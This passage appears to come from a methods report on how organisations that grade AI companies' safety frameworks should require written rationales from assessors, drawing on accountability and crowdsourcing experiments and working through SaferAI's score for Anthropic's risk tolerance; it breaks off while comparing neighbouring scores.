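A forecaster who gave the correct answer the same probability on every yes-or-no question would score 0.33 if that probability were about 59%, and 0.28 if it were about 63%. The advantage of outcome accountability grew over the ten months, which fits the idea that these forecasters were learning what worked. The advantage was less clear for individual forecasters than for group averages. The process group was slightly worse by one measure of individual accuracy, and the two groups did not differ significantly by another.

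The comparison between accountable forecasters and the unaccountable group, which did worse with a score of 0.41, is much weaker because the unaccountable forecasters joined by a different route, used a separate platform and had no training. Chang and colleagues say in their methods that assignment within that platform was random, but warn in their results that the groups were not well matched. Training probably does not explain the gap, because outcome-accountable forecasters without training scored 0.27. Feedback might explain it, because the unaccountable group received none and so had fewer chances to learn from their mistakes.

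Process-accountable forecasters wrote more persuasive justifications than outcome-accountable forecasters but made less accurate forecasts. Raters who read a justification by a process-accountable forecaster changed their own forecast 10.6% of the time, compared with 8.2% for justifications by outcome-accountable forecasters. These changes were usually in the right direction, but neither group's justifications improved raters' accuracy more than the other's. This is a reason to be wary of judging AI risk scores by how convincing their rationales are.

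Chang and colleagues say that they could test only one design for each kind of accountability and that a different set of guidelines might have done better, so the tournament does not show that process accountability is worse in general. The forecasters also found out within months whether they had been right, and outcome accountability seems to have owed its advantage to what they learned from this. Someone who scores how well a company would contain a dangerous future model may never find out whether the score was right, so they mostly can't learn in the same way.

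### Regulators and managers

Most accountability experiments have used students. Schillemans (2022), in *Accountability and the Quality of Regulatory Judgment Processes*, notes that the effects tend to be smaller in professionals. The study tested professionals with a version of Tetlock's murder case adapted for people who judge organisations. Participants read 18 pieces of evidence about the bankruptcy of a semi-public organisation, half of them suggesting that its chief executive had mismanaged it and half suggesting the opposite. They then rated the likelihood of mismanagement from 0 to 100 and justified the rating from memory.

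Accountability had no effect on the first two samples, 86 students and 77 regulatory professionals. Conversations afterwards suggested that some participants had missed or ignored the sentence telling them someone would assess their judgement. For a third sample, of 85 judges and other legal professionals, Schillemans made the message harder to overlook by telling some of them they would have to answer to their peers and professors face to face in the workshop.

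This time accountable participants recalled more arguments correctly (p = 0.008) and made fewer factual errors (p = 0.027). They were no more likely to weigh the arguments against each other rather than just list them. All participants had to write a justification, so the gains came from expecting to face other people.

Schillemans counts errors of fact because the case, like an AI risk score, has no correct answer. Fewer factual errors would also benefit AI risk scoring, and the Amazon rationale contained an error of this kind. But Schillemans's participants could not take notes or look back at the evidence. An AI risk assessor can keep the framework open while writing, so better memory helps less.

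The abstract of Schillemans's paper also credits accountability with preventing recency bias, the tendency to give too much weight to the last thing one read, but the main text does not support this. It reports the bias in the first two samples, where the accountability message had failed, and gives no comparison between accountable and unaccountable people for the third sample.

The largest test was *A Field Experiment Testing Whether Accountability Reduces Racial Gaps in Performance Evaluations*, published in *Psychological Science* in July 2026. It covered 3,266 managers at a company, who rated 17,149 employees. The researchers found no evidence that the accountability intervention narrowed the gap in ratings between White employees and employees from racial minorities. They think low statistical power and inattentive managers are unlikely explanations. Similar wording did change people's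 decisions in an online experiment with hypothetical cases.

The study measured a gap between groups and did not compare ratings with a reference answer, so some ratings could have become more accurate while the gap stayed the same. Still, unfair gaps are one kind of error that accountability is supposed to reduce, and the result is a reason not to rely on a sentence in the instructions. Timing may partly explain the result, because managers have usually worked with their employees for months and many have an opinion long before they have to justify it on a form.

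*Accounting for the Gap*, an earlier company study by Emilio Castilla, had a more encouraging result. It followed pay decisions for almost 9,000 employees before and after their company introduced accountability and transparency. Pay gaps by gender, race and foreign nationality shrank afterwards. But the company made both changes together, and without a randomised comparison it is hard to rule out other causes. The changes also involved new procedures for deciding pay, a much bigger intervention than a message to managers.

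### Which results apply to AI risk scores?

Requiring a rationale probably makes assessors read more carefully and feel less certain. Its effect on the accuracy of their scores depends on the task, the audience and the timing, and in AI risk scoring each of these is only partly favourable.

SaferAI's narrow criteria suit process accountability fairly well. The assessor has to find particular commitments in a document and read them correctly, and the checklist excludes much of what is irrelevant. The Index's domain grades are riskier because an expert has to combine many facts of very unequal value. The dilution effect may be the closest laboratory result for those grades.

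Expecting to discuss a judgement with someone seems to affect it more than writing an explanation does. In Tetlock and Boettger's experiment and in Schillemans's, everyone wrote something, but only those who expected a conversation judged differently. In Hoffmann and colleagues' experiments, people wrote explanations for a stranger they would never meet, and their accuracy did not change. This comparison is only suggestive because the tasks were so different. If it is right, an organisation could gain more by telling assessors that someone will question them in person about a few of their scores than by asking for longer rationales.

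AI assessors also know much more about what will satisfy their audience than laboratory participants. Patil, Vieider and Tetlock (2014), in *Process Versus Outcome Accountability*, point out that experimenters usually don't tell participants what counts as a good procedure. Participants therefore choose the most broadly defensible approach they can, which means thinking widely. In an organisation with well-defined procedures, people may only need to follow them, even if the procedures are poor. A published rubric makes scores easier to compare and check, but it may also remove some of the uncertainty that made people think harder in the laboratory.

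Patil and colleagues add that the tone of the instruction could matter. "We ask that you explain" addresses the assessor as a colleague, while "you will be required to explain" may come across as distrust. In most of the older experiments, process-accountable people expected an interviewer who was curious about their thinking, while outcome-accountable people often just received a bonus for correct answers. Some of the advantage of process accountability may therefore have come from friendlier treatment.

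Intelligence analysis may be the profession most like AI risk scoring, as analysts write reasoned judgements about dangerous and uncertain events for readers with strong interests. Tetlock and Mellers (2011), in *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations*, describe American standards from 2007 that require analysts to explain how reliable their sources are and to separate evidence from assumptions. They warn that pressure can change which errors analysts make without reducing the number of errors.

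Suppose an assessor checks 100 AI systems, of which 20 are dangerous. The assessor flags 14 of the dangerous systems and 8 of the safe ones, making 14 errors (6 misses and 8 false alarms). After public criticism for missing a dangerous system, the assessor starts to flag systems on weaker evidence. The assessor now flags 18 dangerous systems and 24 safe ones, so the errors rise to 26. In the standard model that Tetlock and Mellers use, this assessor is exactly as good as before at telling dangerous systems from safe ones and has only lowered the threshold for raising an alarm. The change may be sensible if a miss is much worse than a false alarm, but it doesn't make the assessor more accurate. Pressure from companies that dislike low scores could move the threshold the other way.

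Outcome accountability could expose such shifts, but it is difficult to apply to risk scores. Of the several obstacles Tetlock and Mellers list, one is especially relevant to AI. If a company fixes a problem after reading a harsh score, the danger never appears, and the assessor who was right seems to have been wrong. An organisation could avoid this difficulty by scoring its assessors on small factual questions, such as which risks a framework names, and asking for rationales as well. This would resemble the hybrid condition in the forecasting tournament, where forecasters came within 0.02 of the best Brier score and wrote justifications nearly as persuasive as the process group's. Such scoring would reward accurate reading, but it could not show whether 25% was the right score for what the assessor had read.

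Organisations can control timing more easily than the other conditions, at least at first. They can announce the requirement, and who will ask the questions, before anyone opens a framework. It is harder to keep assessors from forming an opinion as they go. Someone who scores one company on 65 criteria will probably have a view of it by the fortieth, and an assessor who returns for the next edition has last year's scores to defend. Assessors could score all the companies on one criterion before moving on to the next, so that they begin each criterion with a less settled opinion of any one company. Organisations could also give some companies to a new assessor in each edition. Both remedies would take extra time, and neither has been tested on AI risk scores.

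## Choosing what kind of evidence and reasoning to require

An organisation that requires rationales also has to decide what assessors must write. It can ask for a quotation or an explanation in the assessor's own words, and for reasons on one side or both. If assessors start from a suggested score, such as last year's, the organisation can ask for reasons every time or only when they depart from the suggestion. It can also ask for reasons before or after the score. Researchers have tested all these choices, but on web searches, quiz questions, audits and prescriptions rather than on AI companies.

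### Requiring a quotation

Kutlu, McDonnell and colleagues (2020), in *Annotator Rationales for Labeling Tasks in Crowdsourcing*, paid people on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to judge how relevant web pages were to particular searches. One search, for example, was about adopting a dog. Workers chose one of four levels, from "Definitely Not Relevant" to "Definitely Relevant". The researchers used 700 pages and collected five judgements of each page under each of three designs:

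- In the standard design, workers only chose a level.
- In the excerpt design, they also copied two or three sentences from the page to support their choice.
- In the two-stage design, one worker chose a level and copied an excerpt. Four reviewers then saw both, confirmed or changed the level, and explained why in their own words.

In the table, each answer is either relevant or not relevant. Accuracy is how well the answers match existing judgements from TREC, a long-running American programme for testing search engines. Fleiss' kappa is a version of kappa for more than two assessors.

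| Design | Accuracy | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, one worker | 65% | 0.61 |
| Excerpt, one worker | 80% | 0.79 |
| Two-stage, one worker and one reviewer | 85% | 0.85 |

Nobody used the excerpts to produce the figures in the second row, so the 15-percentage-point gain came from requiring them. Workers were less accurate when the researchers separated relevant pages from highly relevant ones. On that task, single workers were right 47% of the time without an excerpt and 64% with one.

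Workers who completed at least 20 tasks took an average of 29 seconds with an excerpt and 27 seconds without, although they took longer while they were learning the task. Requiring excerpts reduced the number of workers needed. A majority vote of five standard judgements was 84% accurate, while three judgements with excerpts came close to 90%. At the experienced workers' speeds, the three judgements take 87 seconds of work and the five take 135. Excerpts can add much more time, however. In the 2007 study by Omar Zaidan and colleagues that introduced the idea, marking the supporting phrases in film reviews doubled the time that careful annotators needed.

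Kutlu and colleagues suggest that an excerpt helps even if nobody reads it because requiring one removes the reward for carelessness. A worker who earns five cents per task can otherwise make more money by clicking at random. But a worker who has to find an excerpt that seems to support a random answer must read the page, and by then answering honestly is no harder. Workers may also expect an excerpt to make cheating easier to detect.

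The researchers inferred this explanation from the better answers rather than observing it directly. Alternatively, careless workers may have avoided the excerpt design because it paid the same for what looked like more work. Experienced workers did a similar share of the tasks in both designs, and the excerpt went with higher accuracy among experienced and inexperienced workers alike, so a change in the mix of the two is an unlikely explanation. Careless workers of either kind could still have gone elsewhere, and an organisation with a fixed panel of assessors would gain nothing from that effect.

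If excerpts mostly discourage carelessness, they should help less when assessors are already careful. A small comparison in *ER-Test* (2022), a paper on training language models with human explanations, fits this. Fleiss' kappa was 0.74 for workers who only labelled texts and 0.70 for workers who also highlighted their reasons. This is weak evidence, because the comparison was a by-product of measuring how long the work took. The researchers had screened the workers beforehand and removed anyone who submitted low-effort answers, whereas Kutlu and colleagues let anyone take part. Professional AI risk assessors probably resemble the screened workers more, so they may gain much less than 15 points.

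### What a second person gains from the excerpt

In the two-stage design, the first worker was wrong about 22% of the pages. Reviewers corrected 82% of these errors and introduced no new ones, which raised accuracy to 96%. A majority vote of one worker and four reviewers also reached 96%. One worker and one reviewer reached only 85%, probably in part because the researchers counted every disagreement between the two as "not relevant", which cancelled some correct changes.

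The kappa of 0.85 is less impressive than it looks, because the reviewers of a page all saw the same level and excerpt, so their judgements were not independent. But accuracy rose, so they did more than copy the first worker.

Sometimes a reviewer could spot an error from the excerpt alone. One worker marked a page "Definitely Not Relevant" to the search about adopting a dog, but cited a passage saying that the dogs listed "all require a new home". The reviewer noticed the mismatch and changed the label. Without the excerpt, the reviewer would have had to judge the page from scratch.

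Kutlu and colleagues also used the excerpts to filter judgements automatically. For each page, they discarded judgements whose excerpts did not resemble anyone else's, then took a majority vote of the rest. This raised accuracy from 92% to 96%. In a separate 2018 study, however, Kutlu and other colleagues found that the same kind of filtering reduced accuracy.

When assessors score AI risk, several may quote the same sentence because it is on the first page of a company's safety framework. If another assessor quotes an exception from an appendix, the filter would discard that judgement because the excerpt is unusual. Unusual excerpts seem more useful for identifying scores to discuss.

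### Why quotations are harder to use for AI companies

An excerpt can show that a page is relevant to a search but not that it is irrelevant, because the relevant part might be elsewhere on the page. Workers who had to support "not relevant" with an excerpt sometimes pasted whatever the page was mainly about, such as an advertisement for Adobe Flash Player, and some just wrote "N/A". The researchers considered requiring excerpts only for relevant pages, but feared this would make "not relevant" the easy answer.

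Low AI risk scores often depend on something missing. SaferAI gave Amazon 25% partly because its framework does not mention persuasion, but quoting the thresholds Amazon does list cannot show that persuasion is not mentioned elsewhere. *VeriTrail* (2025), a paper on detecting unsupported claims in AI-generated text, handles this with two labels. Annotators who said that the source refuted a claim had to quote the refutation, while those who found nothing either way could choose "Insufficient Evidence". A scoring organisation could copy this, but it would need to guard against assessors who choose the second label because they did not look hard enough. It could ask them to list the documents they searched and the search terms they used.

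Scores for a whole company raise other difficulties:

- They depend on many passages and on how much each one matters, which a single quotation can't show.

- Inventing support is easy for an expert. Crowd workers had never seen the page before, whereas someone who knows Anthropic's policy well can find a sentence to support a B or a C in seconds.
- Without reference answers, nobody can check whether quotations make these scores more accurate.

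### Quotation or free text?

Free text lets assessors refer to the rubric and explain how the evidence leads to the score, but it has a weaker record than quotation in crowdsourcing. Kutlu and colleagues cite a 2017 image-labelling study by Joseph Chee Chang and colleagues, in which asking for written justifications made workers more accurate only if other workers then used the justifications. They also cite a 2016 experiment by Ryan Drapeau and colleagues, in which workers justified an answer and then saw an argument for the opposite one. This generally raised accuracy, but spending the same money on more workers raised it more.

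Some fact-checking experiments require both a source and free text. In *Can the Crowd Judge Truthfulness?* (2021), for example, Roitero, Soprano and colleagues asked crowd workers to rate statements about COVID-19, give the URL of a source and justify the rating in writing. Workers can write such a justification in their own words or copy sentences from the source. *In Crowd Veritas* (2025), which also covers crowd fact-checking, reports slightly fewer errors among workers who copied. This suggests that copied text is not a sign of laziness, but it is weak evidence about what to require, because the workers chose whether to copy, and better workers may be more likely to read the source and use its text.

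These experiments don't show which kind of rationale is best for AI risk scores, but an organisation can require both a quotation and a free-text explanation. The reviewer needs the explanation to see why the score is 25% rather than 50%, and the quotation to avoid searching for the passage. The error in SaferAI's Amazon rationale was easy to find because the assessor supplied both.

### Contrary reasons and confidence

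People who have chosen an answer tend to think of reasons why it is right. Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980), in *Reasons for Confidence*, tested whether writing down reasons why their answer might be wrong would make people's confidence more realistic. Participants answered two-choice general-knowledge questions, such as whether the Sabines belonged to ancient India or ancient Rome, and gave the probability, from 50% to 100%, that each answer was correct.

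In the first experiment, 68 people answered ten questions normally, then ten more after listing in a table every reason they could find for and against each answer. Their average confidence fell from 72.0% to 69.7%. Their share of correct answers rose from 62.9% to 66.9%, though this rise was not statistically significant. Overconfidence, measured as average confidence minus the share of correct answers, shrank from 9.1 to 2.8 percentage points.

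The second experiment was closer to a normal scoring form. People chose an answer, wrote one or two reasons and then stated their confidence. Each group also answered some questions without writing reasons, which gives a baseline for its overconfidence in percentage points:

| Reasons written | Overconfidence without reasons | Overconfidence with reasons |
|---|---|---|
| One supporting reason | 9.8 | 9.4 |
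| One contrary reason | 7.4 | 5.2 |
| One of each | 6.7 | 5.7 |

None of these reductions was statistically significant on its own. Koriat and colleagues also calculated a calibration score, which measures the gap between people's confidence and the share of answers they got right at each confidence level. Only people who wrote a contrary reason improved significantly on this score. Writing a supporting reason made almost no difference, presumably because people think of supporting reasons anyway.

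Surprisingly, writing both a supporting and a contrary reason did not work better. Koriat and colleagues read the answers and found that the contrary reason often just qualified the supporting one. An assessor could do the same by writing "Amazon's thresholds cover three major risks, although the list could be longer". The second half looks like a contrary reason but gives the assessor no cause to reconsider the score. A request for "strengths and weaknesses" may get many answers like this, whereas asking for the best argument for a different score is more demanding.

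Contrary reasons are also hard to write. The researchers excluded 11 of the 66 people in that group because they wrote only or mostly supporting reasons. An organisation that adds a box for contrary reasons should expect some assessors to fill it with more reasons supporting their score.

Later results were mixed. *Option fixation* (Sieck, Merkle and Van Zandt, 2007) reports that other researchers had difficulty replicating the effect. In *Insightful or Wishful* (2010), lawyers predicted whether they would achieve their goals in real cases. Those who first gave reasons why they might fail were no more realistic in their confidence than the others.

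Sieck and colleagues had more success with another method. They asked people to choose between two answers, then showed them each answer separately and asked how likely it was to be true, as if they had never seen the other. Confidence and overconfidence both fell in two experiments. The researchers think people normally settle on the more familiar answer and explain only why that one is right, and that judging each answer separately makes them consider the other properly.

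This method would fit a rubric well. An assessor could separately rate how well the evidence meets the anchor for 25% and the anchor for 50%. If both ratings are high, the score is less certain than 25% alone suggests.

In Koriat and colleagues' experiments, giving contrary reasons made participants' confidence significantly more realistic, but the gains in accuracy were too small to be statistically significant. If an organisation collects only a score, an assessor who becomes less sure has nowhere to record that doubt. Requiring contrary reasons makes more sense if assessors can also give a range, such as "25%, possibly 50%".

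### When listing both sides misleads

Auditors often write memos to justify their judgements. *The Effects of Alternative Justification Memos on the Judgments of Audit Reviewees* (Agoglia, Kida and Hanno, 2003) compared three types. One group of auditors wrote a supporting memo, which defends the conclusion. Another wrote a balanced memo, which presents evidence on both sides. A third wrote a component memo, which divides the task into parts and lists the important positive and negative evidence for each.

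The auditors were assessing a company's control environment, the management attitudes and arrangements meant to prevent fraud. The case came from a real client that had suffered fraud. Yet auditors who wrote component memos, the format that looks most thorough, thought the control environment was more likely to prevent fraud than the other two groups did.

Agoglia and colleagues attribute this to the mix of evidence. Most facts about the client were favourable, as they can be even when a company has fraud. Auditors who listed the important evidence for every part paid attention to a larger proportion of favourable facts.

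Suppose that an AI company's documents contain 20 relevant facts, 15 favourable and 5 unfavourable. An assessor who lists them all by topic produces a page that is three-quarters favourable. Another assessor, who must give the three most important facts on each side for the whole company, produces an even split. Neither proportion measures the company's risk, because a single unfavourable fact, such as the chief executive's power to overrule every safeguard, may matter more than all 15 favourable ones.

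The type of memo also affected the auditors who reviewed the work. A reviewer who relies on the evidence an assessor selected can be biased by that selection, even if every fact in it is correct.

An experiment with one client can't show which memo format is most accurate in general. If the client had been honest and well run, the favourable judgements might have been more accurate. But the experiment shows that the format can change the judgement even when the evidence stays the same, so an organisation should use one format for every company it compares.

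AI risk assessors probably face the same imbalance, because companies write most of the documents about their own safety work. The AI Safety Index would have this problem if the Future of Life Institute asked experts to list strengths and weaknesses under all 37 indicators before giving a grade. SaferAI's fixed weights offer some protection, because ten favourable quotations on one criterion do not increase that criterion's weight. However, the number of quotations may still impress an assessor scoring that criterion.

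### Requiring reasons only for departures

Assessors sometimes start with a suggested score, such as last year's score, a company's rating of itself or a draft by an AI model. Requiring assessors to give reasons only when they change the suggestion saves a lot of writing, but it also makes accepting the suggestion the easiest option.

In *The effect of justification type on agreement with a decision aid*, Jones, Brown and Wheeler (2001) compared people who never had to justify their judgements, people who always had to, and people who had to only when they disagreed with a decision aid. The aid was a tool of the sort auditors use, which recommends an answer. Always having to justify judgements improved performance when people had no aid. When they had one, it made no difference to their performance or their agreement with the aid. Having to justify only disagreement made people agree with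 the aid more often in all conditions. There was partial evidence that it also led to better performance than always having to justify.

Greater agreement with a suggestion is useful only if the suggestion is good. In a made-up example of 200 scores, assessors with no rule about departures correct half of the wrong suggestions and wrongly change a tenth of the right ones. Adding the rule halves both kinds of change.

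| Suggestions that are right | Final scores right, without the rule | Final scores right, with the rule |
|---|---|---|
| 180 of 200 | 172 | 176 |
| 120 of 200 | 148 | 134 |

The rule helps slightly when 90% of the suggestions are right and does considerable harm when 60% are. An organisation cannot tell which row applies unless it knows how accurate its suggestions are, and few AI risk scores have a reference answer to check them against.

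People may defer too much even without such a rule. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) reviews evidence that people typically defer to automated tools and pay more attention to whatever they emphasise. Explanations can make this worse by increasing people's trust in wrong recommendations. An AI model that drafts a score with a fluent rationale could therefore be harder to correct than one that drafts only the score.

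Some clinics, for example, use software that warns doctors when an order may conflict with guidelines. Doctors can cancel the order, or go ahead and type a justification that colleagues will see in the patient's record. MDedge's *Behavioral interventions cut inappropriate antibiotic prescribing* describes a randomised trial in which two interventions, one of which was requiring a visible justification, cut inappropriate prescribing by 5.2 and 7.0 percentage points compared with educating doctors alone.

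The justifications can be poor. *A Qualitative Description of Clinician Free-Text Rationales Entered within Accountable Justification Interventions* examines 560 of them, from pilot studies on opioids, risky drug combinations and unnecessary tests. They averaged 28.7 characters, only slightly longer than "benefits outweigh risk", a common entry. In about a third of cases the doctors typed nothing, and the software recorded that they had given no justification. Three physicians rated the clinical appropriateness of 65% of the justifications as uncertain, partly because they could not see the rest of the patient's record.

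Requiring a written rationale can therefore change decisions without giving a reviewer much to check. A doctor who has no good reason to prescribe an antibiotic may cancel the order and write nothing. But the doctors were departing from clinical guidelines, which usually have much better evidence behind them than last year's score for an AI company.

The choice of default answer also matters. Under the EU AI Act's rule on sensitive uses, the default is the high-risk label, so accepting it without giving reasons leads to too much caution rather than too little. If a company's own rating were the default, assessors would have to write more to disagree with the company than to agree, when an independent assessment should require the opposite.

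### Reasons before or after the score

There is only weak direct evidence that assessors should write their reasons before scoring so that the reasons can influence the score. In Koriat and colleagues' first experiment, which worked well, people wrote their reasons before choosing an answer, while in the second they wrote them afterwards. To test whether the order mattered, the researchers asked another 44 people to write one reason for each answer before choosing. These people's confidence was no more realistic than when they gave no reasons, and the same was true of the group that wrote one reason for each answer after choosing. The first experiment may have succeeded more because people wrote down every reason they could find than because they wrote them before choosing.

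The researchers point out that they couldn't stop people from silently choosing an answer before writing anything. This probably happens often if Sieck and colleagues are right that people quickly settle on the more familiar answer. Assessors may therefore choose a score before thinking through their reasons, even when the form puts the box for reasons above the box for the score. Similarly, when an AI model explains before scoring, the explanation may not be what determined the score.

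An organisation can separate the steps more firmly by giving them to different people. At the Future of Life Institute, staff collect the evidence and outside experts assign the grades. The experts can't choose evidence to suit a grade, although staff who have a view of a company could still select evidence that supports that view. SaferAI's first scorers do both jobs, but they could collect quotations for all twelve companies on a criterion before scoring any of them. This would at least make it harder to look for evidence to support a particular score.

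Having assessors review their own scores may also help. Schafer and Schafer (2009), in *Justification and self-review*, found that inexperienced auditors made more favourable fraud judgements when they liked the client. Having to justify their judgements was not enough to remove this bias, but reviewing them was effective. An assessor who admires a company's researchers could have the same bias, and self-review might reduce it more than moving the rationale box on the form.

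### Which requirements suit which scores?

For narrow criteria like SaferAI's, a quotation with a page number and a sentence linking it to the anchor is a sensible minimum. Providing the quotation takes little extra work if the assessor has to read the framework anyway. When a score depends on something missing, the assessor can replace the quotation with a list of the documents and terms searched.

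Contrary reasons take more work, and the evidence that they help is less consistent, so they seem best kept for scores where a mistake would matter. A 20-word argument for a different score on each of SaferAI's 780 entries would add 15,600 words to an assessment that already has more than 100,000. SaferAI could instead ask for one only where moving a score by one step would change a company's rank. Meta and Google DeepMind, which are one point apart, would have many such scores, while a company far from those ranked next to it might have none.

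Quotations are less useful for broad grades like those in the AI Safety Index, because the experts already have the evidence on their grading sheets and the hard part is weighing it. Free text suits these grades better. The Institute could ask each expert for the few facts that decided the grade and the strongest fact against it, limiting the number of facts so that a long list of minor strengths does not obscure a serious weakness.

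When assessors update an earlier edition or check an AI model's drafts, most scores may stay the same, so asking for reasons only for changes could save work. An organisation that does this could reduce the drawbacks by also asking for reasons for a random 10% of unchanged scores, chosen only after the assessor has finished. On a form the size of SaferAI's, this would add at most 78 rationales. Assessors would then know that they might have to defend any score they accepted, and the organisation would get some idea of how often the suggested scores were wrong.

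## Writing the rationale for one score, step by step

Under SaferAI's criterion 2.1.1.1, assessors check whether a company's safety framework defines a risk tolerance, at least in words, for every risk it covers. A risk tolerance is the maximum risk the company is willing to accept. Stelling and colleagues gave Anthropic 25%. This score is a good worked example because there is little evidence to read and a reasonable assessor could argue for 10% or 50% instead.

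Anthropic's framework is called the Responsible Scaling Policy. SaferAI assessed version 2.2, from May 14, 2025. Anthropic replaced it with version 3 in February 2026, so a rationale should give the version in its first line.

### What each score means

SaferAI uses the same seven anchors for every criterion. The table shortens them and shows which companies got each score on 2.1.1.1.

| Score | Anchor | Companies |
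|---|---|---|
| 0% | Not mentioned at all | None |
| 10% | Barely acknowledged, with almost no details | Google DeepMind, NVIDIA, Naver, Cohere |
| 25% | Partially addressed, with sparse details | Anthropic, G42, Microsoft, Amazon, Magic |
| 50% | Moderately addressed, with important gaps | OpenAI, xAI |
| 75% | Well addressed, with minor gaps | Meta |
| 90% | Excellently addressed, in comprehensive detail | None |
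| 100% | Fulfilled to the highest possible standard | None |

The steps are smaller at the ends of the scale (10 and 15 points) than in the middle (25 points). Stelling and colleagues explain that telling absence from minimal presence takes more precision than telling two middling scores apart. An assessor can often choose between 0% and 10% by searching the document, but the choice between 25% and 50% depends on what counts as "limited" or "decent" information. Finer steps in the middle would probably produce more disagreements without making the scores more informative. *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* similarly warns that its own six levels of quality might be hard to tell apart.

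Assessors also need to work out what general anchors mean for each criterion. SaferAI's 50% anchor mentions "evidence of partial implementation", but it is unclear what partially implementing a definition means. The published scores suggest the following reading, which is a reconstruction and not SaferAI's wording. At 25%, readers have to infer the company's limit from other parts of the framework. At 50%, they can tell roughly how much harm would be too much, at least for some risks. At 75%, the framework describes unacceptable outcomes for every risk area it covers. An assessor who writes down something like this before scoring is more likely to score twelve companies consistently.

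### State the claim

The first step is to write the claim that the assessor will score. Here it could be "Version 2.2 of the Responsible Scaling Policy sets out the maximum risk Anthropic will accept in each risk area it covers."

SaferAI's checklist says the tolerance should be clear and explicit, may be a scenario rather than a number, and may be the same for every risk area. It suggests measuring chemical and biological risks in deaths, and cybersecurity risks in economic damage.

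Probabilities belong to the next two criteria, on which Anthropic scored 0%, and are not on this checklist. In its entry for 2.1.1.1, SaferAI nevertheless advises Anthropic to express its tolerance "ideally" through probability and severity. The advice is reasonable, but an assessor who took points off here for missing probabilities would penalise Anthropic three times for the same gap.

The rationale should also include the exact wording of the criterion. In July 2025, a score sheet with SaferAI's criteria, the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025), required a tolerance "for most risk", while the later paper requires one for all risks. xAI's score fell from 90% to 50% between the two and Meta's from 90% to 75%, while Anthropic's stayed at 25%. The new wording may explain much of xAI's fall, because its framework gives a figure for misuse (more than 100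 deaths or over $1 billion in damage) but no tolerance for loss of control, an omission that matters more if the criterion covers every risk. But xAI also published a new framework in August 2025, so the scores alone are not enough to tell which change was responsible.

Google DeepMind's score is harder to explain. Stelling and colleagues report that changes in version 3.0 of its framework weakened its score on 2.1.1.1. But the score was 10% in July 2025, before version 3.0 came out, and it is also 10% in the paper. Perhaps SaferAI raised the score in between and then lowered it.

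### Fix which documents count

SaferAI counts only the framework itself, not model cards or research papers. It also left out Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework, a second policy from December 2025, because the Responsible Scaling Policy was more comprehensive.

Assessors should settle this before they look for evidence. Otherwise they can accept a helpful research paper for a company they like and reject a similar one for a company they don't. Stelling and colleagues give an example of evidence their rule excludes. In 2022, Anthropic described open-ended red teaming, in which testers look for risks nobody has thought of yet. The framework does not mention it, so Anthropic got 0% on that criterion.

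### List the evidence

Each piece of evidence needs a place, so that a reader can find it, and a date, which here is the same for the whole document. These passages from the policy bear on Anthropic's score:

| Passage | Place | How it bears on the score |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic will "keep risks below acceptable levels" | Executive summary | Promises a limit but doesn't define it |
| Safeguards are "intended to mitigate risk to acceptable levels" | Executive summary | Same promise, still undefined |
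| CBRN-3: a model could significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds to make or obtain CBRN weapons and use them | Page 6, according to SaferAI | Describes a dangerous scenario |
| CBRN-4: a model could help a team with the skills of new PhD biologists come close to a world-class state bioweapons team | Page 16 | Describes a worse scenario in more detail |
| AI R&D-5: effective training compute could grow about 1,000-fold in a year | Page 16 | Gives a number, but for AI progress, not harm |
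| Anthropic might lower its required safeguards if a competitor went ahead without equivalent ones | Page 13, footnote 17 | Suggests that the accepted risk could change |

CBRN-3, CBRN-4 and AI R&D-5 are capability thresholds, levels of ability at which Anthropic requires stronger safeguards.

SaferAI's entry for 2.1.1.1 quotes only the first three passages. The other three come from its entries for other criteria. The most important omissions are the two passages on page 16, because they are the most detailed scenarios in the list and so support a higher score. The entry's reference to page 6 may also be wrong, since another entry quotes text about the same CBRN threshold from page 4.

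### Record what is missing

Anthropic's score depends mainly on SaferAI not having found a definition, so the rationale should list the search terms as well as the quotations.

Many of SaferAI's 0% entries contain only the words "No relevant quotes found", and an entry for Amazon shows why this is risky. In its written entry on Amazon's risk culture, SaferAI gives 0% and reports no relevant quotes. But the checklist for risk culture includes continuous updates of the framework, and three entries later SaferAI quotes Amazon's promise to "revisit this Framework at least annually". SaferAI's results table lists Amazon at 10% for risk culture, and Amazon's 20% for culture as a whole is consistent only with the 10%. An assessor who had to list the checklist items searched for would probably have found the promise.

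Even a perfect search shows only that something is missing from the document, because the company may have it and not publish it. This is less of a problem for 2.1.1.1, where the claim is about what the policy sets out. A thorough search can establish that "The policy does not define acceptable risk", but it gives much weaker support for "Anthropic has not decided how much risk is acceptable", which is a claim about the company.

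How much less depends on how often companies publish the risk tolerances they have. Suppose 50 of 100 companies have an internal risk tolerance. If 45 of them publish it, 55 frameworks will lack one, and only 5 of those 55 companies (9%) will have a private tolerance. If only 20 publish it, 80 frameworks will lack one, and 30 of those 80 companies (38%) will have a private tolerance. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that detailed commitments may expose companies to legal liability, which gives companies a reason not to publish.

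SaferAI answers that companies should publish these things anyway, and that a low score means the framework "likely describes inadequate risk management". That is a fair standard for a document meant to let outsiders hold a company to account. But under it, a company with strong private practices can score below one with weak practices and better paperwork. A scheme that scores what companies actually do should not score undisclosed practices as 0%. It could mark the evidence as missing and give a range of scores.

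### Argue against the score

After matching the evidence to the 25% anchor, the assessor should look for the best case against that score. For Anthropic, the best case is that its capability thresholds are effectively a risk tolerance, even though the company doesn't call them that. Under SaferAI's rubric, a risk tolerance can be a scenario, and "someone with a basic science degree makes and uses a biological weapon" is a fairly clear one. SaferAI itself calls the thresholds a "proto-risk tolerance".

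At least one other assessment of the policy was more generous. In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025), another sheet with the same title, compared companies' frameworks with the EU's Code of Practice. It says version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy "defined a qualitative boundary of acceptable risks", which is close to what 2.1.1.1 requires.

The main reply is that a capability threshold is not a limit on risk, because Anthropic can deploy a model that has crossed one if the required safeguards are in place. Anthropic accepts whatever risk remains after the safeguards, and the policy describes that risk only as "acceptable". This reply seems right, and it is a good reason not to give Anthropic 90%. To decide whether it also justifies 25% rather than 50%, the assessor has to look at companies on either side.

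### Compare the neighbouring scores

OpenAI got 50% on the same criterion, one level above Anthropic. SaferAI describes OpenAI's tolerance as implicit too, and takes it partly from the company's capability thresholds. OpenAI's leaders can also accept the risk that remains after safeguards. So neither "Anthropic's tolerance is only implicit" nor "the thresholds don't limit the remaining risk" explains why Anthropic scored lower.

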